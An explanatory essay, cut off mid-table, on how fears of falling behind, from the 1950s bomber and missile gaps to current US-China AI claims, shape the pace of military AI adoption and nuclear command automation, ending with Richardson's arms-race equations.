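# How Fear of Falling Behind Affects the Pace of Military AI and Nuclear Automation

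## What strategic gaps, military autonomy and nuclear command systems are

A perceived gap is a state's belief, true or false, that a rival is ahead, or will soon be ahead, in a capability that matters for war. The term covers false beliefs because a government that wrongly thinks itself behind can order the same crash programme as one that really is behind. The best-known false gap is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American officials and politicians wrongly credited the Soviet Union with a lead in long-range missiles. Governments now make similar claims about artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and military planning, and some people fear that the same reasoning will spread to the systems that control nuclear weapons. Some distinctions are needed before anyone can say whether such beliefs cause states to field these systems sooner or hand more decisions over to them.

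An official who warns of a gap may believe that the rival has the better force now, that the rival is behind but catching up, or that the rival's lead would be irreversible. Suppose state A has 100 armed drones and adds 10 a year, while state B has 80 and adds 30. B is behind but catching up. At these rates, the two forces will be equal after one year and B will lead from then on. The figures don't show that B's lead would last, because A could build faster, copy B's design or buy something that shoots drones down. An official who claims the lead would be irreversible must also explain why, for instance by arguing that the first state with a certain kind of AI could use it to improve its AI faster than anyone else could follow.

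These beliefs affect policy in different ways. A state that believes it is behind has a reason to buy whatever it lacks. A state that is ahead may hurry because it believes a rival is catching up, so two states can fear falling behind at the same time without either misreading the figures. The belief that a lead can become irreversible is the strongest excuse for skipping a test, because a six-month delay then looks like a permanent loss, while a faulty system looks like something engineers can repair later. This belief is also very hard to check, because the evidence for it lies in the future.

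### Decision support, autonomous weapons and automated launch

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes actions while a person decides, such as a program that ranks satellite images for an analyst. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that flies to an area, picks out a vehicle and strikes it is an autonomous weapon, even if a person launched it and chose the area.

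The main American text on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it kept the definition of an autonomous weapon from the first version, issued in 2012. Usage outside the directive is much looser. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary on a pending update, argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse them with semi-autonomous and operator-supervised systems. Comparisons of two countries' stocks of "autonomous weapons" are therefore valid only if both counts cover the same kinds of systems.

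"Human in the loop" means that a system cannot act until a person approves. Under human monitoring, by contrast, the system acts unless a person stops it. Requiring approval does not ensure careful review. An operator with four seconds for each proposal is in the loop but may do little more than press a button. The United States has not made human approval a general rule for conventional weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, in the version before its 2023 revision, neither banned such weapons nor required a human in the loop.

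The American commitment is more explicit on nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress also stated as policy, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

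That commitment rules out an automatic retaliation system, which launches, or releases authority to launch, when sensors indicate an attack and nobody can reach the leaders. Many writers call such a system a dead hand, and the Soviet Union's Perimeter is the usual example. It need not contain any AI, since a few sensors and a fixed rule are enough. Its designers may also have chosen the targets years in advance. The machine takes over all or part of the decision to retaliate.

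### From a missile launch to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures for detecting an attack and ordering or withholding a launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from NC3, the means of carrying it out. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the American architecture consists of some 250 ground, space and airborne systems. The steps below follow the American case, for which the public record is unusually full; other nuclear states may divide the work differently.

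Infrared satellites detect the heat from a large missile's engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to the commands responsible for air defence and nuclear forces and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars can detect the missile about ten minutes after launch, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of American launch authority. Software has long handled much of this work. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that early-warning systems use rule-based programs, which apply fixed rules written by people, to identify a launch and its trajectory before human operators validate the result.

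**Assessment.** The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes how staff combine the sensor data with intelligence, read automated displays of the event, and then confirm what they see by voice with the sensor sites. Wherever possible, they want two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault or reflection that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to do so in the other. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) then judges whether the data are valid, and the official assessment of an attack on North America rests partly on that judgement.

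Officers start an emergency conference with advisers, then add increasingly senior officials, and the president if the warning holds up. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president immediately. Knight-Boyle distinguishes this conference, where participants work out what is happening, from a nuclear decision conference, which begins once they turn to strike options. People decide whom to wake, what to recommend and when to move from one conference to the other, and the equipment supplies the secure lines they talk over.

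Only the president can authorise a launch, and the Congressional Research Service notes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, though doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. The president can pick a prepared option, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait. The president carries a card with a code that proves his or her identity to the command centre but does not unlock any weapon.

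The command centre turns the launch order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and can send it within a minute. Crews compare its authentication codes with codes from a locked safe, then turn their keys. Each squadron of 50 silo-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* adds another function, which is to keep control of surviving forces after the first order.

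People are thus involved at every step from assessment onwards, but they do not all exercise the same judgement. Launch officers underground confirm that an order is genuine, but Knight-Boyle observes that they would have almost no idea why it came, and so no basis for judging whether it is lawful. The president and, to some degree, the senior officers around the president judge whether to fire, using information that machines helped to assemble. Shanahan worries about modern AI in particular, because a model in an ordinary intelligence system, well removed from launch controls, could shape what leaders believe about an attack without their knowing it.

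### Second strikes, launch on warning and the security dilemma

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the standard example. If an enemy destroyed every American silo and bomber base, submarines at sea could still fire, and the enemy knows it. A disarming strike is a first attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces or command before they can retaliate. AI that could reliably find submerged submarines or mobile missile launchers would make such a strike more feasible, so Shanahan counts it among the most destabilising uses, even though it would not fire weapons itself.

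Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the incoming warheads land. A state might want this option if its own missiles are easy to target. The silo-based missiles in the American Midwest cannot move and an enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits may lose them.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast perhaps half that. By Knight-Boyle's figures, radar confirmation takes roughly the first ten minutes, sending the order takes one, and the silo missiles can fire two minutes after crews receive it. That leaves about 17 of the 30 minutes for everything else, including finding the president, and analysts estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to decide. Several of these timings come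 from a reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, rather than from official data, so they are approximate. They still show why a president might have to decide before radar has confirmed what the satellites detected.

Critics of launch on warning point to the false alarms of the Cold War and argue that, without the option, a president would have to wait for better information. Its defenders reply that nothing forces a president to use it. They think a president and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both a prompt and a delayed response strengthens deterrence. The dispute depends largely on whether a president with minutes left would feel free to wait. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, think American policy pushes the president towards launching. Waiting is easier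 to defend if a state's missile submarines would survive an attack, and a state that begins to doubt it could retaliate after a first strike has more reason to shorten its decisions or automate them.

Fear can also spread through steps that nobody intended as threats. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes another less secure and prompts a response. Suppose a navy trains software on sonar recordings to protect its ships from submarines. A rival sees that the same software might find its missile submarines, so it puts its land-based missiles on higher alert. The navy's government now faces missiles that the rival could launch sooner, and it may conclude that it was right to worry. This can happen even if the software works poorly, as long as the rival believes it might find its submarines.

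A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, a hotline or an exchange of data, that reduces misjudgement without limiting forces. For example, if a state gives advance notice of a missile test, the other side's warning crews know what the launch is when they see it.

### Four ways to measure pace

The pace of deployment is how quickly a system goes from development to military use and how quickly people hand decisions over to it. No single number measures both.

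Spending is the easiest measure to find. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034, or about $15 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. That total includes aircraft, radars and satellites, and covers both maintaining old equipment and buying new equipment, so it can't be used to measure how much AI enters the system. Spending can also rise because a programme is late.

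Another measure is the time from prototype to use, though people can dispute both the start and end dates. The United States launched the first satellite of its current hardened communications network for nuclear and conventional forces in August 2010. In February 2024, the head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that the satellites were fully deployed but the command-post terminals were not quite there. More than thirteen years after the first launch, whether the system was finished depended on whether one counted the terminals. Software is even harder to date because a force can replace a program many times without any obvious moment of first use.

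Waived testing is close to what people usually fear about an arms race. A US Defense Department official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit the development of any particular system, so review is the main limit it places on development. CSIS explained that under the earlier version, a project needed either a demanding review by senior officials or an exemption, which cyber weapons had. If waivers became more common, deployment could speed up without any change to the written policy. Human Rights Watch asked the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Unless the department publishes its reviews, outsiders cannot tell how many exceptions it makes.

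The last measure is how much authority people delegate. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes revised American targeting doctrine that includes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. That would be a large increase in delegated authority even if it required no extra spending. So far the shift is a forecast, and the Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Actual practice can run ahead of written authority or lag behind it.

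A military can also adopt AI quickly without delegating any decision to use force. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development on 31 August 2026, and that it took effect on 8 September. Eight days is very quick for a military bureaucracy, but it doesn't show how quickly programmers changed their habits. A programmer who lets a model draft code delegates some of the writing but no decision about firing a weapon, yet an index of "military AI adoption" would still count the change. Conversely, a government could automate its most serious decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons, by wiring old sensors to a launch system with a simple fixed rule and no modern AI.

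## How states come to believe they are behind

A government can rarely inspect a rival's weapons, so it estimates them from what it can observe and fills in the rest with assumptions. The best record of how this goes wrong comes from American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s and early 1960s. The CIA and the State Department have declassified many of these estimates, including the footnotes in which one agency disagreed with the others. Analysts later worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so anyone can now compare that number with what each agency believed. Nobody outside government can yet make a similar comparison for military AI.

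### The bomber gap

In July 1955, ten Soviet M-4 "Bison" jet bombers flew past the stand at a Moscow air show, turned round out of sight, and flew past again with eight more. Western observers thought they had seen 28 aircraft. Analysts projected from this that the Soviet Union would have 800 by 1960.

Better evidence did not help at first. In July 1956 an American U-2 spy plane photographed 30 Bison bombers at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases. In November 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 150 to 250 of the bombers by 1958 and more than 600 by the mid-1960s. The count of 30 was right, but those bombers were the whole fleet, and the other bases had none.

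By April 1958 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates at the CIA, thought Soviet bomber production was winding down. The Air Force replied that the missing bombers might be coming from factories in three cities that no U-2 had photographed. A flight over one of the cities in December 1959 found neither the bombers nor the capacity to build them. The Soviet Union made only 93 M-4 bombers, and they lacked the range to attack the United States and fly home.

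### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. It put two satellites into orbit soon afterwards. American radar and listening posts could track the test flights but did not show whether the Soviet Union was deploying missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a secret CIA history from the early 1970s that the agency has since released, describes how analysts tried to find out.

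At first the analysts estimated what Soviet industry could do. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could field 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact.

Two months later, a panel of missile specialists from industry and the armed services reviewed the test record again. The panel had last met in November 1958, after ten Soviet tests, and had expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. By August there had been 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not the crash programme the agencies had believed it to be. But the forecast barely changed, and the panel still thought that the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

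Officials who lowered an estimate of Soviet missile strength had to defend the change in Congress. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing to find out why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, answered that his analysts simply had more evidence, and the committee's counsel cross-examined him until the end of the afternoon.

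The agencies then revised their forecasts several times. The table gives their successive figures for Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963. Later analysis put the true number at 91.

| Date of estimate | Majority view or CIA director | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | low end of that range | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
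| September 1961 | 75–125 | no dissent | about 250 |

The short-range forecasts were less accurate. In February 1960 the majority expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but it had four. The Air Force's own forecast for that date, 185, was within the majority's range, so the CIA shares responsibility for the error.

The agencies disagreed more about what Soviet leaders wanted than about what they had seen. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an August 1960 estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the agencies conceded that they had no direct evidence of the rate of missile production and could not positively identify a single operational launch site. They therefore reasoned from Soviet strategic ideas, production habits and the apparent pace of the programme. They also calculated how many missiles the Soviets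 would need to wreck the American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful. The Air Force thought that Soviet leaders would settle for nothing less than military superiority and would therefore want many missiles.

Army intelligence objected in a footnote that the lack of evidence was itself evidence. It argued that much of what the agencies had collected pointed to few missiles, and that dismissing this as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The search for launch sites supported the Army. According to Parkinson and Potter, a working group examined about 95 suspected locations in early 1960, confirmed only the known test range, and rated none of the others even probable. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a force of the predicted size would have needed many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, and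 nobody could find them.

The Air Force answered that the collectors were missing the sites. Nobody could refute this, because the U-2 had covered only part of the Soviet Union. The flights stopped after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, describes disproving such a claim as proving a negative. Only pictures of every possible missile site could show that there was no large force.

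American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and the first successful mission brought back more usable film of the country than all the U-2 flights together. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and Khrushchev had almost nothing. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, needed enormous support facilities, and used super-cold fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long, so the Soviets had decided to wait for a smaller successor. The Americans had seen them test it repeatedly and had assumed they meant to deploy it.

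In early September 1961, a CIA memorandum judged the existing estimate of 50 to 100 Soviet launchers "probably too high" (Office of the Historian). Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and kept its estimate at about 50. By then the United States had 57 ICBMs.

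### What the belief did to procurement

Many of the weapons that people associate with these scares predate them. The Air Force already had the B-47 bomber and had just introduced the longer-range B-52 when the Bisons circled over Moscow. Its staff then pressed for faster B-52 production. The United States eventually built more than 2,000 B-47s and almost 750 B-52s, but the published figures don't separate the aircraft it would have bought anyway from those it bought out of alarm.

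The same problem arises with missiles. The Navy started work on Polaris, a missile that submerged submarines could fire, in 1956, before the Soviet test. The Air Force won approval for Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile for underground silos, early in 1958, a few months after the test. According to Bird and Bird, the reaction to the Soviet successes of 1957 started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. This is good evidence that alarm led to quick funding, but weaker evidence of how large the forces would have been without it.

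John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and, almost immediately after becoming president in January 1961, announced that he had ordered faster work on Polaris and on missiles in general. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *First Hundred Days New Frontier* (1961), the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said three days later that the department would speed up the Polaris programme by nine to ten months and pay for this with money that Congress had already granted but nobody had yet committed. Of the effects on record, this comes closest to a direct measurement of pace. The first Polaris submarine had already gone on patrol in November 1960, under Eisenhower, so the order affected later submarines. The nine to ten months were also an announced target, which is weaker evidence than a record of when those submarines arrived.

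McNamara had been looking at satellite photographs. Within days he told reporters that he did not think the country was in any danger from a missile gap. Time's *Action in the E Ring* called this his one public stumble. Republicans were delighted, and their party newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*.

The biggest decisions came after that remark. On 28 March 1961 Kennedy sent Congress a revised defence budget that, according to Time, added ten Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and 150 Minuteman missiles with a stand-by production line. Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) presented the changes as the result of a reappraisal of all defence strategy that he had ordered in January. The official forecast was still the one from August 1960, which projected 400 Soviet launchers by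 mid-1963. The CIA was still re-examining its evidence on 8 May, according to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). So in March the defence secretary doubted the gap, while the government's formal estimate still implied one.

Some of the expansion was also smaller than it sounded. A witness in *Missile Hearings* (1961) told Congress that the Air Force would add three squadrons of 50 Minutemen in silos and postpone a rail-mobile version. Three squadrons of 50 make 150 missiles, so Time's "additional" Minutemen appear to have replaced others in the plan. The same budget dropped two planned squadrons of Titan, an older and larger ICBM. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *March 28, 1961* adds that Kennedy sped up the retirement of the B-47, phased out the Snark missile and reduced the B-70 bomber to a research project. It also says he asked for half of the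 strategic bombers to stand on ground alert. This cost little and added no weapons, but it meant the bombers could be used sooner.

Eisenhower had planned $41.8 billion for defence in fiscal year 1962, and the proposed changes added $2.0 billion, or about 5 per cent, according to a budget table in the Office of the Historian's collection. About $1.2 billion of the increase was for procurement of all kinds, including troop transports.

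The United States kept ordering missiles after September 1961, when its intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara recommended 100 more silo-based Minutemen, 50 mobile ones and six more Polaris submarines for fiscal year 1963. By the middle of the decade, Time's *More for Less* reported, the United States had more than 850 land-based ICBMs and more than 300 Polaris missiles, and its ready nuclear striking power had tripled in four years. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 350 ICBM launchers in mid-1965, according to an estimate in the Office of the Historian's collection. The Pentagon did eventually stop adding Minutemen, but by then the force was much larger and the gap had been gone for years. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a set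 of recommendations on strategic forces, proposed staying at the 1,000 Minutemen already approved.

One explanation is momentum. Fear of falling behind had led to production lines, contractors and bases that nobody wanted to close, even after the fear faded. President Lyndon Johnson came close to this view in 1967, when he told an audience that satellites had shown earlier guesses about Soviet missile numbers to be far off, and that the country had been building things it didn't need.

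The other explanation is that the planners had stopped thinking about the gap. The United States expected to absorb the first blow, so it wanted missiles that would survive one, however many the Soviets had. Time made the same argument in 1961 and dismissed counting missiles as a "meaningless drill in arithmetic". McNamara's draft fits this explanation rather well. He budgeted about $18.7 million for each mobile Minuteman and $4.6 million for each silo-based one. A planner who only wanted to outnumber the Soviets would have bought the silo-based ones. The March cuts also fit, since several fell on older and more vulnerable weapons.

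These explanations are compatible, and I have seen no evidence that would separate them cleanly.

The timing supports the narrow claim that belief in a missile gap led the new administration to speed up a Polaris programme already under way. It gives much weaker support to the popular claim that this false belief produced the thousand Minuteman missiles.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

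Satellite photographs could disprove the missile gap because an ICBM in 1961 needed visible launch pads, fuel plants and large construction sites. Software needs none of these where it is used. A program that proposes targets can run on a server in an ordinary office and be copied to any number of headquarters. A photograph of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside plan air strikes or do civilian work. Even complete satellite coverage could not show what software a rival has, as pictures of every Soviet railway line eventually did for missiles, so an official who says that the rival's best systems are hidden is even harder to refute than the Air Force was in 1960.

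Software is also easier to fake. The trick over Moscow took 18 real bombers, but a company can make its drones look autonomous by filming them while pilots steer from off camera, and viewers have no way to tell. Even a genuine demonstration does not show how the system would cope with bad weather, jamming or an enemy who has studied it. A state can also hide a good system by never showing it, so rivals may underestimate its capabilities as well as overestimate them.

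Analysts who can't count the systems often estimate spending instead. The best-known estimate came from a 2018 speech in which an American Air Force general said that China had spent about $12 billion on AI in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. The number spread through Washington and added to the fear that the United States was losing, although MIT Technology Review found its origin "something of a mystery".

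*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimated that China's public spending on AI research and development was a few billion dollars in 2018. Acharya and Arnold started with the Chinese finance ministry's report on national spending that year, then used other agencies' calls for proposals and researchers' descriptions of funded projects to judge how much of each budget line went to AI. They had only low to moderate confidence in their estimate, but were more confident that the true figure was not in the tens of billions. The data were sparse and the estimate relied on many assumptions, as the South China Morning Post explained in *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*.

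According to CSET, China's AI spending is hard to count because China publishes its spending in large lump sums with no line for AI, and its defence spending is especially opaque. Even when a project clearly involves AI, the budget rarely shows how much of the money is for research. For example, the money for an AI surveillance system may also cover the cameras, aircraft, radio links and contractors. American budget documents have the same problem. Two analysts can therefore reach very different totals from the same contract if one counts the whole system and the other counts only the AI research. This may explain some of the gap between $70 billion and a few billion, but nobody can check while the source of the larger number is unknown.

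A later CSET study gave American officials more reason to worry. Its researchers examined more than 18,300 public contracts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They found that the PLA could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence*. This is consistent with the earlier study, because China can be spending far less than $70 billion and still match the Pentagon if the Pentagon's own spending is also modest. An official who had heard only the earlier result might wrongly conclude that the United States was far ahead.

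### How Chinese writers saw American military AI

Chinese specialists seem to have overestimated American military AI, much as Americans overestimated Soviet missiles during the missile gap. In 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 that CSET analysed, PLA officers, defence engineers and academics tended to credit the United States with better military AI than open-source reporting supported, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment and forces. They worried that American AI would overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command systems or cut the time China would have to respond to an attack. They often cited the perceived gap as a reason to speed up Chinese research and investment.

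According to the same articles, the PLA lacked data, technically trained people and advanced chips. Chinese writers seem to have exaggerated a real gap, whereas the Americans of 1960 thought they were behind when they were ahead. CSET could compare the Chinese writers' claims only with public information, so some of the apparent overestimates may have been fair if the Pentagon had good systems that it kept secret.

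*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers a longer period, from 1988 to 2022. The study examined all 140 articles in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, more than 800,000 characters of text. Researchers read each article and used software to count words. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined.

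The first of the 140 articles, from 1988, called for "some sense of urgency" about American decision-support software. Few others followed until 2015. Interest then rose quickly after the Pentagon launched its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its lead over China and Russia through new technology, and after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. Neither event involved a new American weapon in the field, but Chinese officers saw AlphaGo, a civilian program, as a preview of automated command.

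In 2016, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University argued that China could catch up in mechanised equipment by buying newer versions, and in information systems with time. But a country that fell behind in AI, he thought, might never catch up, because war might leave it too little time.

The effect of these articles on Chinese policy is harder to judge. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, less than a year after the White House had published two reports on AI, and the plan resembled the American documents closely enough for foreign analysts to call it an imitation. The timing and the resemblance suggest that American statements influenced the plan, but they don't show that the plan made any military system arrive sooner. The study's method also over-represents enthusiasts, since an officer who thinks AI is overrated is less likely to write an article with both words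 in the title. Li Hao and Du Yanbo did warn in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring confusion and disorder to the PLA, but few of the others shared their caution.

The two samples come from the same kind of journal and overlap in time, so they may well share articles, and their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. The first ends in 2020 and the second in 2022, before chatbots had become ordinary office tools, so neither can establish what Chinese officers believe in 2026. But the mistake CSET found could easily recur, for example if a Chinese analyst took the forecast in the revised American targeting doctrine of 2026 for a description of current practice.

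*The US Factor* lists headlines from the same years about American executives, officials and academics warning that China was winning or had already won. In one 2021 report, the Pentagon's former software chief said China had already won. Each country had prominent people who were sure it was behind. They could all have been right only if they were talking about different things, for example if China led in surveillance and the United States in chips, but most of the headlines referred only to "AI".

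### Commercial models and military use

Commercial AI models are the part of the field that outsiders can compare directly. Anyone with access to an American and a Chinese model can give both the same problems, score the answers, and repeat the test when either country releases a new model. The scores have known weaknesses, since a developer may have trained its model on the test questions or may be withholding a stronger one. But evaluators who disagree can rerun the test, which was not possible with the Air Force's list of suspected launch sites.

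A general can learn fairly little from a country's lead on a public benchmark. Before a language model affects a battle, a military has to connect it to its own sensors and records, run it on networks that an enemy will attack, train officers to use it and decide how far to trust it. Suppose country A has the better model but uses it only to draft memos on an office network, while country B has connected a weaker one to its drones and artillery. B would have the advantage in a war even though A leads on every public benchmark. No public benchmark measures how well a military has done this work, and most of the obstacles that CSET found in Chinese journals were problems of this sort.

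People therefore use the gap in AI models as a stand-in for the military gap, because it is the one they have a number for. The model gap is reasonable evidence of what a country could build. Treating it as evidence of what the country has fielded repeats the reasoning that led from Soviet factory capacity to the estimate of 500 Soviet missiles.

### Who gains from a gap

Bird and Bird write that, before the satellites, each armed service took positions in the joint estimates that reflected how the figures would affect its share of the defence budget. The largest overestimates came from the Air Force, the service most likely to profit. It owned the bombers and the land-based missiles, so a large Soviet missile force was an argument for more of both. The Army and Navy, which stood to lose money to the Air Force, gave much lower figures.

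Opposition politicians also gained a campaign issue, and leaked estimates gave them material. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that classified intelligence projected as many as 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963, more than twice even the Air Force's figure in the formal estimate a few months later. Khrushchev, too, gained prestige and leverage over Berlin by claiming missiles he did not have. But his bluff also helped frighten the United States into building a force that outnumbered his for years, so it may have hurt his country more than it helped.

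The general who announced the $70 billion came from the Air Force, but in AI, companies now have a stake too. MIT Technology Review noted that the Pentagon had come to use the race with China as a primary tool for recruiting help from technology firms. In *The US Factor*, the writer who says that China "urgently needs to catch up" works for China Electronics Technology Group, a defence electronics company. He may be sincere, but his employer would be likely to receive money spent on catching up.

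An agency's self-interest is a reason to check its estimate, but it doesn't prove the estimate wrong. The Army and Navy had as much to gain from low estimates as the Air Force had from high ones, and they came closest to the truth. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its estimate for mid-1961 was wrong by a factor of at least 35. Sincere analysts with poor data produced most of that error. Self-interest seems to better explain how quickly the agencies corrected their estimates. Between August 1960 and September 1961, the CIA's side cut its forecast for mid-1963 by more than two thirds, to the correct number, while the Air Force, with access to the same photographs, still forecast nearly three times the true figure.

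### When the rival really is ahead

Some gaps are real, and estimators sometimes underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union launched an ICBM and a satellite before the United States did. In the September 1961 estimate that ended belief in the missile gap, U.S. intelligence agencies also confirmed, with more confidence than before, that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. Most were within range of NATO targets in Europe, so West Germany had little reason to feel relieved. The agencies added that Soviet planners apparently wanted more of these launchers than the agencies had thought.

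The Soviet ICBM force did eventually grow, as Penkovsky had warned, from four launchers in mid-1961 to 38 a year later and 91 in 1963. American intelligence put it at 205 to 235 in mid-1964. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployment. An official review in 1979 found that over the decade the agencies had been about right on when new multiple-warhead missiles would enter service and had overestimated some Soviet construction, but had underestimated how quickly Soviet missiles became more accurate and how fast the number of warheads grew. Satellites can easily photograph launchers, but they cannot see the guidance equipment that largely determines a missile's accuracy, just as they cannot see software.

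People often argue that a government unsure of a rival's strength should lean towards the high estimate, because being surprised is worse than overspending. This is sound for some purchases. A submarine that can survive an attack is useful whether the enemy has four missiles or four hundred, so a planner can buy it without knowing which estimate is right. The argument works less well for skipping a test or handing a decision to a machine, because those steps expose the state that takes them to accidents and false alarms, whether or not the rival was ever ahead. Leaning towards the high estimate can also feed a security dilemma.

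## Models of states reacting to each other's arms

A government that overestimates its rival may order more weapons, and the rival may respond with more of its own, so the effect of the original mistake can grow. Mathematical models of arms races can help estimate how much it grows and under what conditions. The best-known early model is by Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English mathematician, weather forecaster and pacifist who studied the causes of war.

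### Richardson's equations

Richardson wrote one equation for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' arms, measured as either spending or a stock of weapons, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. If k is 0.4, the first country adds 0.4 units a year for every unit its rival has. The constants a and b measure how much the cost of a country's own arms restrains it. If a is 0.5, the first country cuts 0.5 units a year for every unit it already has. The constants g and h represent hostility, which leads a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

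Arms settle at a steady level if ab > kl, which Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. The first country then ends up with (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) units and the second with (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). These levels become enormous as kl approaches ab, because the denominator approaches zero. If kl exceeds ab, there is no level at which two hostile countries stop adding arms.

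In Richardson's equations, states neither bargain nor look ahead. He thought people followed fixed traditions and mechanical instincts, and he wanted to know what would happen if nobody stopped to think.

### What happens when both sides overestimate

In the basic equations, each country knows exactly how many arms the other has. To add misperception, suppose each overestimates the other's arms by a fraction m. The first country then reacts to (1 + m)y instead of y, and the second to (1 + m)x instead of x. The condition for arms levels to settle becomes ab > (1 + m)²kl.

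This example uses invented numbers, with a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.4 and g = h = 1. Time is in years, and both countries start from zero.

| Overestimate by both sides | Arms of each after 10 years | Arms of each after 50 years | Level at which each settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
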